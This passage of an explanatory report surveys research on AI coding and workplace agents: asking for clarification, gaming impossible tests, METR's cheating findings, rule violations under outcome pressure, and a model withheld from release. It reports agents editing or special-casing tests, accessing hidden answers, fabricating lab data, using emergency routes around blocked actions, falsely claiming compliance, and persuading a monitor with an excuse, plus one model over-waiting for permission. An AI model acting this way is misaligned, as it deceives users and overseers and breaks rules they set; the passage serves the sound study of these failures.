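The harness also affects how often an agent asks for clarification. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, the small model Codex-5.1-mini did so in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness but only 10.5% in OpenCode. They suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as a separate action.

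Some of the improvement has to come from the models. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave models either complete or shortened descriptions of software bugs. Without encouragement to ask questions, the models almost never did. With the prompt wording that worked best for each, Claude Sonnet 3.5 correctly judged whether it needed to ask in 84% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 89%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any wording, although it programmed about as well as Sonnet 4.

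When the researchers required the models to ask questions, Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with complete descriptions, compared with up to 80% for Sonnet 3.5. The Claude Sonnet models searched the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. DeepSeek-v2 often asked about technical details that a user wouldn't know. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a project on training models to ask better questions, also considers whether the user can answer them.

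Training can make an agent better at deciding when to ask for clarification. An agent trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. Its overall accuracy, which also counts not asking when the instruction is complete, was 84%, the highest of the methods compared. Both figures come from a test of short instructions, so they don't show whether the agent would ask at the right moment three hours into a job.

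### How often agents game a test

An agent that games a test has usually understood what the user wanted, so more information won't necessarily stop it. To measure how often agents game tests, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench*, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the written description. For example, a test might require 30 January plus four days to be 4 February instead of 3 February. They told the models to follow the description and, if a test was wrong, to stop and explain why. Any run that passed the tests had therefore gone against the instructions.

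GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks based on real software projects when one test had a wrong answer, but only 2.9% of shorter, self-contained problems with the same flaw. When the tests for the software projects contradicted each other, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%, and o3 passed 49%. To pass, some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised them.

Every task behind these rates lacked an honest solution, which is when the incentive to cheat is strongest, so the rates don't mean that GPT-5 cheated on half of its ordinary work. But people do make impossible requests in practice, and a user who doesn't know that a request is impossible will probably be glad to hear that all tests pass.

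Zhong and colleagues also measured several remedies on the tasks with contradictory tests.

| Remedy | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter prompt, short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter prompt, short problems | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter prompt, software projects | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter prompt, software projects | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
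| Option to stop and call a person, software projects | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and call a person, software projects | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The loosest prompt asked the model to follow the description and pass all tests. Even without the words about passing all tests, GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time. The strictest prompt, which told the model to examine the tests critically and to stop if one was wrong, worked much better on short problems. So a clear goal may matter less than a clear instruction about what to do when the goal can't be met.

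On larger projects, the stricter wording helped only a little. The option to stop accounted for most of the improvement in the OpenAI models but helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Taking that option ended the run at once, whereas the normal set-up reported the failed tests and had the model try again. A goal command that keeps restarting an agent needs a similar exit, such as Claude Code's rule that the judge can declare a condition impossible.

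Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero, but the models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Letting them read but not edit the tests kept their honest performance and blocked the method that Claude models used most, but it didn't prevent them from writing code that recognises a test. A team could give the agent visible tests that it can't edit and keep a hidden set for the final check, although the researchers didn't try this combination.

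Having another model look for cheating worked less well. Claude models caught 86–89% of the cheating on short problems, but only 42–65% on software projects. In one case, Opus 4.1 wrote that it had followed a faulty test to keep the program compatible with older versions, and the monitoring model accepted this explanation. A separate model that checks whether an agent has reached its goal could accept a similar excuse.

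### How cheating clouds time horizons

METR's time horizons also depend on tests that agents can game. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested on its standard harness (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. For example, the model had obtained information about hidden tests and expected answers. In its own safety report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results", according to Research & Development World.

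The model's 50% time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts these runs.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons would take more than 16 months to grow that much. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

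Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting it as failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, but it may have cheated only because the shortcut was easier. Leaving out the runs with cheating avoids both problems but removes all the data for several long tasks, which matter most for measuring a strong model. METR concluded from other test results and the long-term trend that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models.

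The usual rule also works only if METR detects the cheating. An undetected shortcut counts as a success and makes the estimated horizon too long. METR also says its prompts and the wording of its tasks can affect how much a model cheats, so a high rate of cheating isn't due to the model alone.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI could detect more serious problems too. METR would worry more about a future model that showed much less of this behaviour, since it might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions or tone.

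The trend across models is mixed. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than the public models METR had tested before it. *ImpossibleBench* generally found more cheating among more capable models, although the newer Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Developers therefore can't count on the problem disappearing as models improve.

### Breaking rules to reach the result

An agent can also produce a result the user really wants in a way that the user, the employer or the law forbids. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) built 40 simulated workplaces to test this in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*. In one, the agent recruits patients for a clinical trial that needs at least 50 people a day. The records contain 30 eligible patients and 25 whose laboratory results are just above the limit. An honest agent would invite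 30 people and miss the target. One model instead treated the 25 results as apparent typing errors and replaced them with invented ones.

Each workplace came with two prompts. One ordered the agent to ensure a particular result, such as a statistically significant effect in an analysis. The other only made clear how much depended on that result. Neither told the agent to break a rule, and the standing instructions described the rules it had to follow. The table gives the share of runs with a serious, intentional violation for six of the 12 models in the May 2026 version.

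| Model | Prompt orders the result | Prompt only presses for it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.5% | 25.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 37.5% | 30.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 45.0% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.5% | 45.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 69.2% | 56.4% |

The direct order made only a small difference. Across all 12 models, the models broke the rules in about 34% of the cases with an order and 29% of those with only pressure. In 83% of the pairs, the model either broke the rules under both prompts or kept them under both. Softer wording therefore offers little protection. The situation mattered more in at least one comparison, where two jobs required nearly the same analysis of experimental data. Models broke the rules in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal article and in 4.5% when applying to renew a research grant.

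A model may commit a violation while pursuing a target even if it can recognise the violation afterwards. Li and colleagues later showed each model its own runs and asked it to judge them, and Grok 4.20 judged 46 of its 49 violations unethical. Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain most of the violations.

Newer models weren't reliably better. The researchers compared nine of them with their predecessors in the same workplaces. The violation rate rose from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5, and from 40.0% for Grok 4.1 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. It fell in five other families, including Gemini Pro (from 55.6% to 43.8%), but only the two increases were too large to attribute to chance. Other language models scored all the runs, and no people checked the scores. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 40 workplaces, but a sample that small means it could still commit them in up to about 9% of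 similar workplaces.

### Persistence and the place of a rule

Agents that work alone for hours often have instructions to keep going. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested how such instructions affect an agent that can finish its task only by breaking a rule. It ran 12 open models on 97 situations in seven fictional organisations with documents, staff and office software. In one situation, the agent had to pay out a research grant that needed two signatures and had only one. Nobody was available to sign, so the agent could either stop and report the problem or break the rule.

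In some runs the rule was in an internal document that the task referred to, and in others the user stated it in the request. The persistent agents had instructions to finish the task, and the harness sent them back to work up to six times if they stopped early.

| Where the agent found the rule | Violations without persistence | Violations with persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
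| User's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |

Agents that broke a rule in a document had nearly always seen it. In runs with persistence, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before 98.3% of the violations, and in a sample of those runs, the agent had written the rule down before acting in 89%. The reason agents gave most often for overriding the rule was the user's goal. Half of the violations that persistence added came before the harness had sent the agent back, so the opening instruction to finish was enough to cause those.

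Repeating an important rule in the request cut violations by about four-fifths, so it looks like an easy and effective remedy. The position of the rule may not explain the whole difference, because the user's version also named the items the rule covered, while an agent using the document had to work these out from the office software. The remedy also requires the user to know the rule, and an employee who delegates a payment may never have read the finance department's procedure.

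The averages hide large differences between models. When persistence was combined with a rule placed in a document, GLM 5.3 broke the rule in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b broke it in 89.7%. Choosing a different model could therefore matter more than any change to the prompt. The study didn't include the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and it used only one harness.

Permission limits can stop a violation without the agent's cooperation, but they have to cover every route to it. In the most common kind of violation, the normal route was blocked and the agent used an emergency option meant for other situations. In one run, the software rejected the agent's attempt to sign under a colleague's name, and the agent then released the orders through the emergency option. Ji and colleagues propose having the operating system block destructive actions until a person confirms them,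 but they haven't tested how well this works.

A person who reads only the agent's final report may miss the violation. In 12 of 20 sampled reports, an agent running Gemma 4 26B falsely claimed to have complied with the rule, which is a more serious version of the false completion reports described earlier. The researchers scored the runs using the office software's logs, which showed what the agents had done.

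Li and colleagues recommend training models to treat a rule as a limit on which plans they may consider, instead of something to weigh against success. They also recommend training on cases where the rules and the target conflict. They didn't train a model this way, so the effect is unknown.

### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer can also refuse to release a model. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI said the model hadn't stayed within the scope of its tasks (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). The Wall Street Journal reported that it had also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers (summarised in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*).

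People had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. Its problems are consistent with the concern that a more independent agent has more opportunities to exceed its task, but one cancelled model isn't enough evidence that greater independence caused them. We also can't tell from the decision how often the model overstepped, so we can't compare it directly with the benchmark results.

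GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, tends to have the opposite problem, waiting for permission. OpenAI may have made it more cautious after the failure of GPT-6.1, though the change in behaviour alone doesn't establish this. Developers who add OpenAI's suggested instruction to persist should also state which rules the agent must follow and when it should stop. This is because similar instructions, combined with reminders to continue, increased violations in the open models that Lee and colleagues tested.
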